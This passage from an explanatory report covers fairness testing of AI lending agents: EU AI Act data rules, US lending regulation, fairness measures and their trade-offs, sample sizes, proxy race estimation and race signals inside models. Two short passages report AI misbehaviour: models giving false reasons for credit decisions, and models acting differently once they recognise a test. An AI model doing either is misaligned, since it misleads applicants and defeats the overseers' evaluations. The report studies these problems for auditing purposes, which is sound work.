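Full access to the training data would also be of limited use. If a model learned from 10 trillion words, a person reading 500 words a second would need more than 600 years to read them all. Software could search the text for slurs or count how often it mentions a group, but the results wouldn't show how the model will treat a loan applicant. Later training on human feedback changes the model's behaviour, and the lender's instructions change it again. The lender can learn more by testing the model's decisions, which doesn't require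 the training data.

### From good data to fair decisions

The argument that good data lead to fair decisions needs five premises:

1. The lender has checked all the data that can affect the decision.
2. Those data are accurate, current and representative.
3. Data with these qualities contain no unfairness to pass on.
4. The system adds no unfairness of its own.
5. The data stay as good as they were when the lender checked them.

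A lender can check almost everything that goes into an older scoring program that uses 20 fixed facts, but it can't do this for an agent. The agent's model learned from text the lender has never seen, and the agent chooses some of its own documents while it works. In a team, it also reads messages written after the lender's checks.

The claim that the data are accurate, current and representative may be true, but selective labels make it hard to verify.

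Even perfect data can carry historical bias, as in the earlier example of savings. This is a problem for any system that uses such data, not just agents.

The system itself can also add bias. The lender's cut-off, the models in the hiring game and the shop's refund agent all produced unequal results from sound data.

Agents differ most from older software on the last premise, because they write to the records they later read. A lender can check its data in January, and its agent may be working from different data by March.

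Better data often make decisions fairer. In the example of yearly updates, monthly updates for everyone would have closed the gap between the groups. But a partial improvement can create one. In the version of that example where approval rates were equal, group B's files wrongly included 100 paid debts and left out 100 new ones, so the two errors cancelled out. Suppose the lender buys a daily feed of missed payments but still gets news of repaid debts once a year. The feed correctly adds the 100 new debts, but the 100 paid ones stay on file. Group B's files now show 300 unpaid debts instead of 200, and its approval rate falls from 80% to 70%, while group A's stays at 80%.

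### Article 10 of the AI Act

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act sets the data rules for high-risk systems, which include those that evaluate people's creditworthiness and those used for several police tasks. Ordinary customer service is not on the high-risk list, so a shop's refund agent would normally not have to comply. The creditworthiness category exempts systems that detect financial fraud, although a fraud check can stop an application just as a low credit score can.

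Article 10 covers the data that developers use to train, tune and test a system. Developers must track where the data came from and how they labelled, cleaned and updated it. They must state what they assume the data measures and identify any gaps in it. They must also examine the data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, and take suitable measures against any they find. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative, and as complete and free of errors as possible for the system's purpose. Article 10 does not limit how much a system's decisions may differ between groups.

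*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, kept those requirements. It widened the rule on sensitive data and moved it from Article 10 to a new Article 4a. Sensitive data here means the special categories in EU privacy law, such as ethnic origin, religion and health, but not sex or age.

The old rule let developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to find and correct bias. Article 4a extends this permission to companies that use high-risk systems, and to developers and users of other AI, so it would cover the shop. The conditions are strict:

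- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough.
- The company limits access to the data and their reuse, and protects people's identities.
- It does not let other parties have the data.
- It deletes them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- It records why it needed them.

The National Law Review reported that the EU's data protection bodies had recommended that such use remain "strictly necessary". The final text includes that limit.

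These conditions suit a single test better than regular monitoring. A lender that corrects a bias and deletes the data must collect it again to check whether the bias has returned. The bar on sharing also makes purchased models harder to test, because the lender has the applicants' data while the vendor has access to the inside of the model. Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to look for bias, but Article 4a expressly creates no such duty for anyone else.

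Article 10 fits agents poorly because the records an agent retrieves and the memories it saves are not, in the ordinary sense, training or testing data. Other parts of the Act partly address these records and memories. A lender that controls a high-risk system's input data must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative, and the system must keep logs. If a system continues to learn while in use, its developer must limit the risk that biased outputs will affect later inputs. It is debatable whether an agent that only adds to its memory "continues to learn".

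It is also unclear how Article 10 applies to lenders that build an agent on someone else's model. If a high-risk system doesn't use techniques that involve training a model, the article applies only to its testing data. A lender that trained nothing itself might claim this lighter treatment, even though the model it bought was trained on data.

The amended Act also requires a company that supplies a model for a high-risk system to agree in writing what information and technical access it will provide. If a lender turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one, the original developer must disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give access for testing. The developer is exempt if it clearly stated that its system was not to become a high-risk one, which it could easily do in its terms. Neither rule explicitly requires the supplier or developer to hand over the training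 data.

Unlike the ban on individual crime prediction, the duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The amendment postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including credit, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists this delay first among the changes companies should act on. Article 4a already applies, so that developers can look for bias before the deadline.

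Systems already on the market by then can stay exempt as long as their design doesn't change significantly. But an agent's decisions can change a great deal as its memory fills up, even if its design stays the same. A lender that began using an agent in November 2027 might therefore run it for years without having to comply with Article 10.

### Lending rules in the United States

US federal lending law focuses on the decision and the reasons for it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the disparate-impact test from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, effective 21 July 2026.

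The bureau bases its case on the wording of the Act, which bans discrimination "on the basis of" certain traits. It concluded that this phrase does not refer to an action's effects, according to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The earlier regulation had relied on the Act's legislative history instead, according to the bureau's account quoted in Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026). Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reported that the bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposing the rule, and adopted it as proposed.

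The National Fair Housing Alliance, Rise Economy and two companies sued in May, before the October lawsuit mentioned at the start. They argue that the Act does permit claims based on effects. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. The publication expects the loser to appeal and the case to reach the Supreme Court. Lenders have to follow the amended regulation unless a court rules otherwise.

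In the example of North and South, the officers approved equally creditworthy people at different rates because of race, which remains illegal. The model that replaced them had no information about race. If the lender didn't intend to discriminate, the 60-point gap is most naturally a case of disparate impact, which the Act doesn't cover on the bureau's reading. State laws might apply, and so might the Fair Housing Act, a separate law that covers mortgages, under which the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims in 2015.

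The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has also stopped looking for disparate impact in its fair-lending examinations, according to FindKnowDo's *OCC Drops "Disparate Impact" Oversight*. In April 2026, the OCC issued new guidance, shared with other bank regulators, on the risks of relying on models. Its *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026) withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models, including an appendix on compliance. The new guidance covers vendor products and how to validate them, but the OCC left out generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly.

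In November the OCC addressed AI directly in *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework to help its examiners evaluate how banks use AI. The agency uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, following a recent executive order. The framework covers credit decisions and customer service, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Banks may classify risk by the possible consequences, how much agency they give the system and the degree of human oversight, rather than by how advanced the technology is. A simple program that refuses loans by itself would therefore rank as riskier than a sophisticated one that sorts letters.

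That is a sensible way to rank agents, but the framework sets no new expectations for banks. It is meant to supplement existing practices for managing models, and the April guidance on those practices excludes agents. Examiners can therefore ask a bank about its lending agent, but they have no detailed federal standard for judging the answer.

Better Markets, a non-profit group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticised the framework for ignoring the risk that AI will refuse creditworthy applicants without a clear reason. It also objected that the framework omits the basic principle that a bank's board and senior managers are ultimately responsible for the bank's risks. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports that the group also wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI,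 and independent audits of lending models.

The first complaint is weaker than it looks because lenders must already give refused applicants specific reasons, regardless of the framework. A guaranteed explanation could also be false. In the neighbourhood tests described earlier, models attributed their decisions to credit history that was not in the application. The audit proposal is more promising because an auditor could check the stated reasons against the file.

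Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy home loans, have their own AI requirements for lenders. These requirements apply by contract, so they can also bind mortgage companies that the OCC doesn't supervise.

Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned in November that rent and employment records used in underwriting can act as proxies in unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). This complicates the case for using rent records to help people with thin credit files. The same record can show that a tenant pays on time and reveal, through her address, which group she probably belongs to.

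A lender can keep much of the benefit by giving the model only the payment history, without the address or the landlord's name. The lender would also have to enter mortgage payments in the same form. Otherwise, a blank rent field would identify homeowners, and the model could treat tenants as a group again.

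## What bias testing can and cannot establish

Rules about data don't determine how the lender's agent makes decisions, so someone has to test the agent itself. People who ask for a bias test may want to know any of three things: whether a protected characteristic changes the agent's decisions, whether decisions turn out differently for different groups, and whether a difference between groups is unjustified. A test can answer one of these questions well and provide no evidence about the others.

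A paired audit tests whether the characteristic changes decisions. The agent in the opening section approved 70% of group A and 56% of group B. A tester could resubmit group B's 1,000 applications with names typical of group A and change nothing else. If the agent then approved 600 instead of 560, names would account for 4 percentage points of the 14-point gap. If it still approved 560, names would not explain the gap, but neighbourhoods or colleges still might.

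Outcome monitoring, which counts real decisions by group, first revealed the 14-point gap. It can't identify the cause, and a result that shows no gap can hide unequal treatment. For example, an agent that lowers applicants' scores for having group B names, and raises them by the same amount for living in group B's part of town, could have equal approval rates across groups and still fail a paired audit.

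Tests alone cannot settle whether a gap between groups is unjustified. Suppose the gap comes from a minimum savings rule. Tests can show how much worse the agent predicts repayment without the rule, and whether another rule would work as well with a smaller gap. Someone then has to decide whether the rule's benefit justifies the burden on the group it disadvantages. The law may make that decision for the lender, though federal and state rules on disparate impact now differ. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) notes that fairness is a social and ethical idea, and that a tool can meet a statistical standard of fairness and still do disproportionate harm.

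### How the measures constrain one another

Even a tester who only wants to compare outcomes has to choose a measure, and the choice matters because the measures are mathematically related. Chouldechova described this relationship for tools that predict reoffending, and it also holds for loans.

In a group of *N* applicants, let *p* be the share who are creditworthy, *t* the share of creditworthy applicants the agent approves, and *v* the agent's precision, which is the share of approved applicants who are creditworthy.

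- The agent approves *N* × *p* × *t* creditworthy people.
- They make up a share *v* of its approvals, so it approves *Npt*/*v* people altogether.
- The remaining approvals, *Npt*(1 − *v*)/*v*, go to people who would default.
- The group contains *N*(1 − *p*) such people. The share of them who get a loan, the false approval rate *f*, is therefore

*f* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *t*.

The next table applies this to the agent's 2,000 decisions.

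| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| *p*/(1 − *p*) | 3.00 | 1.86 |
| (1 − *v*)/*v* | 0.077 | 0.077 |
| *t* | 0.867 | 0.800 |
| False approval rate, *f* | 20.0% | 11.4% |

A direct count gives the same result. Of the people who would default, the agent approved 50 of 250 in group A and 40 of 350 in group B.

Suppose the lender now raises the approval rate for creditworthy people in group B to 86.7%, the same as in group A, and keeps precision at 92.9%. The false approval rate in group B becomes 12.4%, still well below group A's 20.0%. The lender could raise it to 20.0%, but precision in group B would then fall to 88.9%. Because the groups have different shares of creditworthy people, the lender cannot match all three of these rates at once.

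This explains much of the dispute about COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labelled high-risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. By the formula, if precision and the share of reoffenders caught were equal for both groups, the false alarm rate would be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. COMPAS also caught a larger share of Black reoffenders, which pushed the ratio higher. These figures are based on recorded reoffending, which may differ from actual reoffending.

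### What the impossibility results leave possible

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. Suppose the agent gives each applicant an estimated chance of repaying. They considered three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups.** Of the people in either group who score 80%, 80% repay, and likewise for every other score.
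- **Balance for the creditworthy.** Creditworthy people have the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for everyone else.** People who would default also have the same average score in both groups.

To prove this, let *y* be the average score of creditworthy people and *x* the average score of the others. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its share of creditworthy people, *p*, so (1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*. Rearranged, this is *x* = (1 − *y*) × *p*/(1 − *p*). So *x* must be 3 times (1 − *y*) in group A and 1.86 times (1 − *y*) in group B. Both groups can have the same *x* and *y* only if *y* is 1 and *x* is 0, which means perfect prediction. The only other exception is when the groups have equal shares of creditworthy people, because the two equations are then identical. The theorem applies to human loan officers as well as software.

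The theorem does not show that fairness is impossible, though people sometimes cite it as if it did. It has no bearing on paired audits, because an agent can give the same answer when only the name changes, whatever the repayment rates. A vendor whose agent fails such an audit therefore can't use the theorem as an excuse. The theorem also doesn't justify every gap in outcomes. The calculation above shows that the lender could approve creditworthy people at the same rate in both groups without giving up equal precision.

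A lender can also satisfy some of the conditions together. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) describes calibrated scores that lead to yes-or-no decisions with equal error rates. This does not contradict the theorem, because the calibration applies to the scores and the equal error rates apply to the decisions. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) found that calibration is sometimes compatible with equalising one kind of error. However, this requires disregarding the information about some people, chosen at random, and the gap in the other kind of error grows.

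Keeping the gaps small is easier still. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that even nearly meeting all three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal groups, but how near depends on the size of the gaps allowed. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) examined yes-or-no decisions and found many models that met three such criteria within a small margin, including in experiments on five real datasets. Suppose the lender's new agent approved 85% of creditworthy people and 15% of the others in both groups. Precision would be 94.4% in group A and 91.3% in group B, so the agent would pass on all three measures if a 5-point difference were allowed. It would have to be slightly better than the old agent at judging group B (85% of decisions correct instead of 83%), which is an ordinary technical goal.

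The shares of creditworthy people may not be fixed either. In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, Penn and Patty (2026) assume that people respond to the stakes of a decision, such as the size of a fine or benefit. An institution could then remove the conflict by adjusting the stakes until both groups behaved alike. But it might have to give the same decision different consequences for different groups. A lender that rewarded one race more than another for prompt repayment would be practising disparate treatment.

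### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a lender refuses 10% of group A and 12% of group B. To distinguish that difference from chance, it needs about 3,830 decisions from each group. The figure assumes two conventional standards: a false alarm no more than 5% of the time when the groups are really alike (5% significance), and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size (80% power). With refusal rates *r*₁ and *r*₂, the number per group is

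*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*r*₁(1 − *r*₁) + *r*₂(1 − *r*₂)] / (*r*₁ − *r*₂)²,

where 1.96 comes from the significance standard and 0.84 from the power standard. Here that is 7.84 × 0.1956 / 0.0004.

Halving the gap between two groups' rates roughly quadruples the number of decisions needed to detect it. Telling 10% from 20% takes about 200 decisions per group, while telling 10% from 11% takes about 14,700. With 500 decisions per group, the lender would detect a gap between 10% and 12% only about 17% of the time, so the test would probably show no significant difference whether or not the gap existed.

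A 2-point gap may still matter. If 50,000 people from group B apply each year, the gap means 1,000 more refusals a year. The four-fifths test would not flag it, because the adverse impact ratio is 88/90, or 0.98, which is above the 0.8 threshold.

### Small and overlapping groups

Some groups will never supply thousands of cases. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026) found that a content-moderation system wrongly flagged 2 of 12 safe items whose language could not be identified and 4 of 46 safe items in English, a gap of 8 percentage points. A test of this size had about an 11% chance of detecting such a difference. Detection would have become likely only if the error rate for the smaller group had reached 45% to 50%.

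Some groups are so small that even the worst possible result would not be statistically significant. If a lender refuses half of all applicants, a group of four would all be refused by chance one time in 16, more often than the 5% standard allows. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calculates this limit for different group sizes.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) planted the same gap of 0.15 in groups of different sizes. Its test confirmed the gap in about 9% of runs with 5 people and 95% of runs with 120. The paper recommends treating an unconfirmed gap as unresolved and reporting the raw difference, the number of people and the smallest gap the test could have found. When a group is too small for statistics, it recommends examining which facts the system uses, how the protected characteristic could influence them, and what the organisation's documented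 practice is. For example, a reviewer can see that an instruction to distrust foreign payslips is a problem without testing thousands of cases.

Separate tests of race and sex can also miss disparities between groups defined by both. Suppose an agent reviews equal numbers of women and men from each of two racial groups, A and B. It approves 80% of group A women, 60% of group A men, 60% of group B women and 80% of group B men. The approval rate is 70% for each race and each sex, so separate tests would show no disparity.

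Testing every combination creates the opposite problem of too many false alarms. At the 5% standard, 738 tests would produce about 37 even if the system treated everyone alike. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) tested 738 such subgroups in each of 13 open language models, using 10,000 invented Indian personas with six identity attributes. A standard criterion flagged 7.1% of the subgroups, while the paper's own method flagged 3.0% because it counted only effects beyond the sum of those for the separate attributes. For example, if belonging to group B lowers an applicant's score by 10 points and being over 60 lowers it by 5, the method does not count a 15-point reduction for people over 60 in group B as additional bias. Some combinations did have effects beyond this sum, most strongly gender identity with sexual orientation.

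The distinction helps a developer find the cause, but the older applicant in group B has lost 15 points either way, so a report should also give the total loss.

### When race has to be guessed

When a lender has no record of applicants' race, testers often estimate it from surname and address, usually with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. Suppose 30% of people with a certain surname are Black and 70% are white, and the applicant's neighbourhood is home to 3 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 10,000 white Americans. Multiplying the surname and neighbourhood figures gives 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 for Black and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for white, so the estimated chance that the applicant is Black is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7), or 56%.

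*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) points out that good guesses about individuals' race do not guarantee a good estimate of the gap in approval rates. Suppose the lender approves 60% of Black applicants and 80% of white applicants. Half of its applicants have surnames that give an 80% chance of being Black, and the other half have surnames that give a 20% chance. The approval rates for the two surname groups are then 64% and 76%. The true gap between Black and white applicants is 20 points, but the estimate depends on the method.

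| Method | Estimated gap |
|---|---|
| Give each applicant the likelier race | 12 points |
| Count each applicant partly in both groups | 7.2 points |
| Measure how approval changes as the chance of being Black rises | 20 points |

The last method works because approval falls by 12 points when the chance of being Black rises by 60 points, which implies a gap of 20 points (12/0.6). *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer, 2025) gives the conditions under which the method is reliable. The paper also cites a study of small-business loans in which counting people partly in each group gave a gap of 1.4 points, compared with 2.3 when the researchers used photographs to help estimate race. In a partly simulated test on mortgage data from Los Angeles, the paper's approach cut the typical error in the adverse impact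 ratio from 10.6 points to 2.2.

This approach assumes that surnames are unrelated to approval among applicants of the same race. That may be reasonable for an older scoring program that doesn't use names. It's risky for a language model that processes the whole application, because the model might mark down Black applicants only when it associates their names with Black people.

Errors in guessing race can also exaggerate a gap. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, guessed the race of 1.85 million North Carolina voters from their names and addresses and compared the guesses with what the voters had reported. About 74% of the people labelled Black had reported being Black, but the method labelled nearly a third of Black voters white. The researchers then assigned everyone the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of their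 age and sex in their postcode. Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters' using self-reported race, but $3.42 higher using guessed race. For Hispanic voters, using guessed race shrank the gap from $3.55 to $3.32.

Mislabeling people's race should shrink the measured gap between groups, as in the surname example, but here the errors depended on geography. The method mislabels people more often in areas where one race predominates, and these areas also differ in income and insurance costs. Premiums in this test depended only on place, age and sex, so geographic errors probably mattered more than they would for most loans. Xin and colleagues conclude that tests with guessed race can indicate a problem but can't measure discrimination definitively. They suggest that a trusted third party instead hold people's self-reported race and run the comparison without revealing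 anyone's race to the company.

In May 2026 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed prices and reasons for refusal from the data that lenders must report on small-business loans. Outsiders will therefore have less data for testing those loans for bias.

### Equal decisions with a racial signal inside

Even a precise test with known groups covers only what the agent does, not what happens inside its model. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) examined both. The two Bank of England researchers created 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications, identical in credit score, income, loan size and everything else except the name. They used 15 names associated with Black Americans and 15 associated with white Americans. Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, approved 27.27% of the applications with white names and 27.13% of those with Black names. Its decisions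 differed in only 22 pairs, 12 favouring the white name and 10 the Black name.

Pairing makes this result unusually precise. With a 95% margin of error, the true gap for applications like these is between about −0.5 and +0.7 percentage points. Comparing two unrelated sets of 1,500 applicants would have left a margin of about 3 points either way. But the result comes from a narrow test, in which the researchers used 30 names and a short form, and made the model answer with a single letter. Llama-3.1-8B also treated the names equally in their tests, yet it had the largest gap in the neighbourhood tests described earlier.

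A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which turns it into a long list of numbers. Tripathy and Buckmann subtracted the numbers for each white-name application from those for the matching Black-name application and averaged the results. The difference grew steadily through Gemma's layers and nearly vanished in the last layer, just before the answer.

They then multiplied this signal by up to 40 and added it to 32 applications with white names that the model had approved. When they added it in some of the middle layers, nearly all of the approvals turned into refusals. Pushing refused applications with Black names in the opposite direction rarely produced approvals. In another model, Qwen2.5-14B, the signal had the most effect on approved applications with Black names, so the experiments don't establish a general rule about who would be harmed.

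The signal is evidently there, but its link to race is less certain than it first appears. Differences between names of the same race had much less effect, which the researchers take as evidence that race matters, not just the change of name. But those differences were smaller to start with, so multiplying them by the same number gave a weaker push. Pushes of equal size in unrelated directions would make a better comparison. The pushes were also large. The natural signal was about 1% of the size of the numbers it was added to, and the strongest push was 40 times as large as the signal.

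A signal that the model does not use is not a bias in the sense that matters to an applicant, because the names changed hardly any decisions. Similarly, a loan officer can know an applicant's race and still judge the application on its merits. A model may also have good uses for what it knows about names, such as recognising that a customer is complaining about discrimination.

The signal is better described as a weakness, because equal treatment depends on the rest of the model continuing to keep it from affecting the answer. Tripathy and Buckmann found that people who can alter the system can deliberately undo that equality with little effort, so a lender should control who can change its agent. They propose that regulators also require tests of models' internals. Such tests could reveal risks that a paired audit would miss, but they require access to the internals, and the result depends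 on how strongly the tester intervenes.

### Why a passed test expires

A test result describes the system that took the test. An older credit-scoring program might stay the same for years, but an agent can change in several ways while keeping its name:

- **Model.** The supplier replaces the language model with a newer version. Even if the new one is better at most tasks, it may respond differently to names.
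- **Memory.** The agent stores more conversations and decisions. In the experiment with planted remarks, bias grew over 80 turns with no change to the model.
- **Tools.** The lender connects a new document reader, and the agent starts to see facts that the lender had kept from it.
- **Users.** The lender advertises in a new region and gets a different mix of applicants. Approval rates can then move apart, as in the earlier example of a recession.

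An annual test is therefore a poor fit. A lender would do better to retest whenever it changes the model, instructions or tools, and at intervals as the agent's memory grows. The test has to include the agent's current memory, because an empty memory would hide what the agent has picked up. It should run on a copy of the agent, because an agent that saves the test applications may use them in later decisions about real people.

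The agent may also behave differently because it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether models can recognise tests, describes how this could invalidate results. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how far models' own values skewed their answers, and found that telling the models they were being evaluated greatly reduced the bias. A model might react to an obvious fairness test in the same way, although the bias in that study did not concern groups of people. Evidence on the size of the problem is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation, but also a study in which models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did. Altered copies of real applications, submitted along with ordinary ones,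 would be harder to recognise as a test than hundreds of identical forms with stereotyped names.

Continuous monitoring avoids much of this difficulty because it uses real decisions. It can also reveal changes that nobody thought to test for. But it is slow to detect small gaps. If 500 people from group B apply each month, and the two groups' refusal rates drift to 10% and 12%, the lender needs nearly eight months of data to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. If the rates were 10% and 20%, it would need about two weeks of data.

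Checking more often doesn't solve this. If there is no real difference, a lender that tests for one every month at the 5% standard still has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A stricter monthly standard would reduce that chance, but the lender would then need more cases to detect a real difference. Monitoring works best alongside a fixed set of paired applications that the lender reruns after every change to the system, which can show within hours if the system has begun to respond differently to names. Neither method solves the problem of selective labels.

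### What a test report can claim

A useful report makes claims that another tester could check. It gives the model version, the instructions and tools, the date of the memory copy, the source of the cases, the number of cases in each group, and the smallest gap the test was likely to find. For a result like Tripathy and Buckmann's, the central claim might read: "Changing these 30 names altered the approval rate by 0.1 percentage points, with a margin of error from −0.5 to +0.7, in 1,500 pairs of invented applications."

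The table gives proper claims for other common results, with the overstatements that a reader should distrust.

| Result | Proper claim | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| Names made no difference | The agent did not respond to these names on these applications | The agent ignores race |
| Approval rates were equal | The groups had similar approval rates in this period | Creditworthy people had equal chances |
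| A small group showed no significant gap | The test could not rule out a gap below a stated size | There is no bias against this group |
| Guessed race showed a gap | The gap lies in a stated range, depending on the method | The gap is exactly this large |
| Approval rates differed, but names made no difference | Something other than these names produced the gap | The gap is justified |
| The agent passed every test | This version passed on this date | The agent is certified as fair |

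If the lender claims that a remaining gap is justified, the report should give the evidence for this separately from the measurements: which factor causes the gap, how much accuracy the lender would lose by dropping that factor, and which alternatives the lender tried. It should also name the person who decided that the loss of accuracy outweighed the harm to refused applicants, so that a regulator or court knows whom to question.
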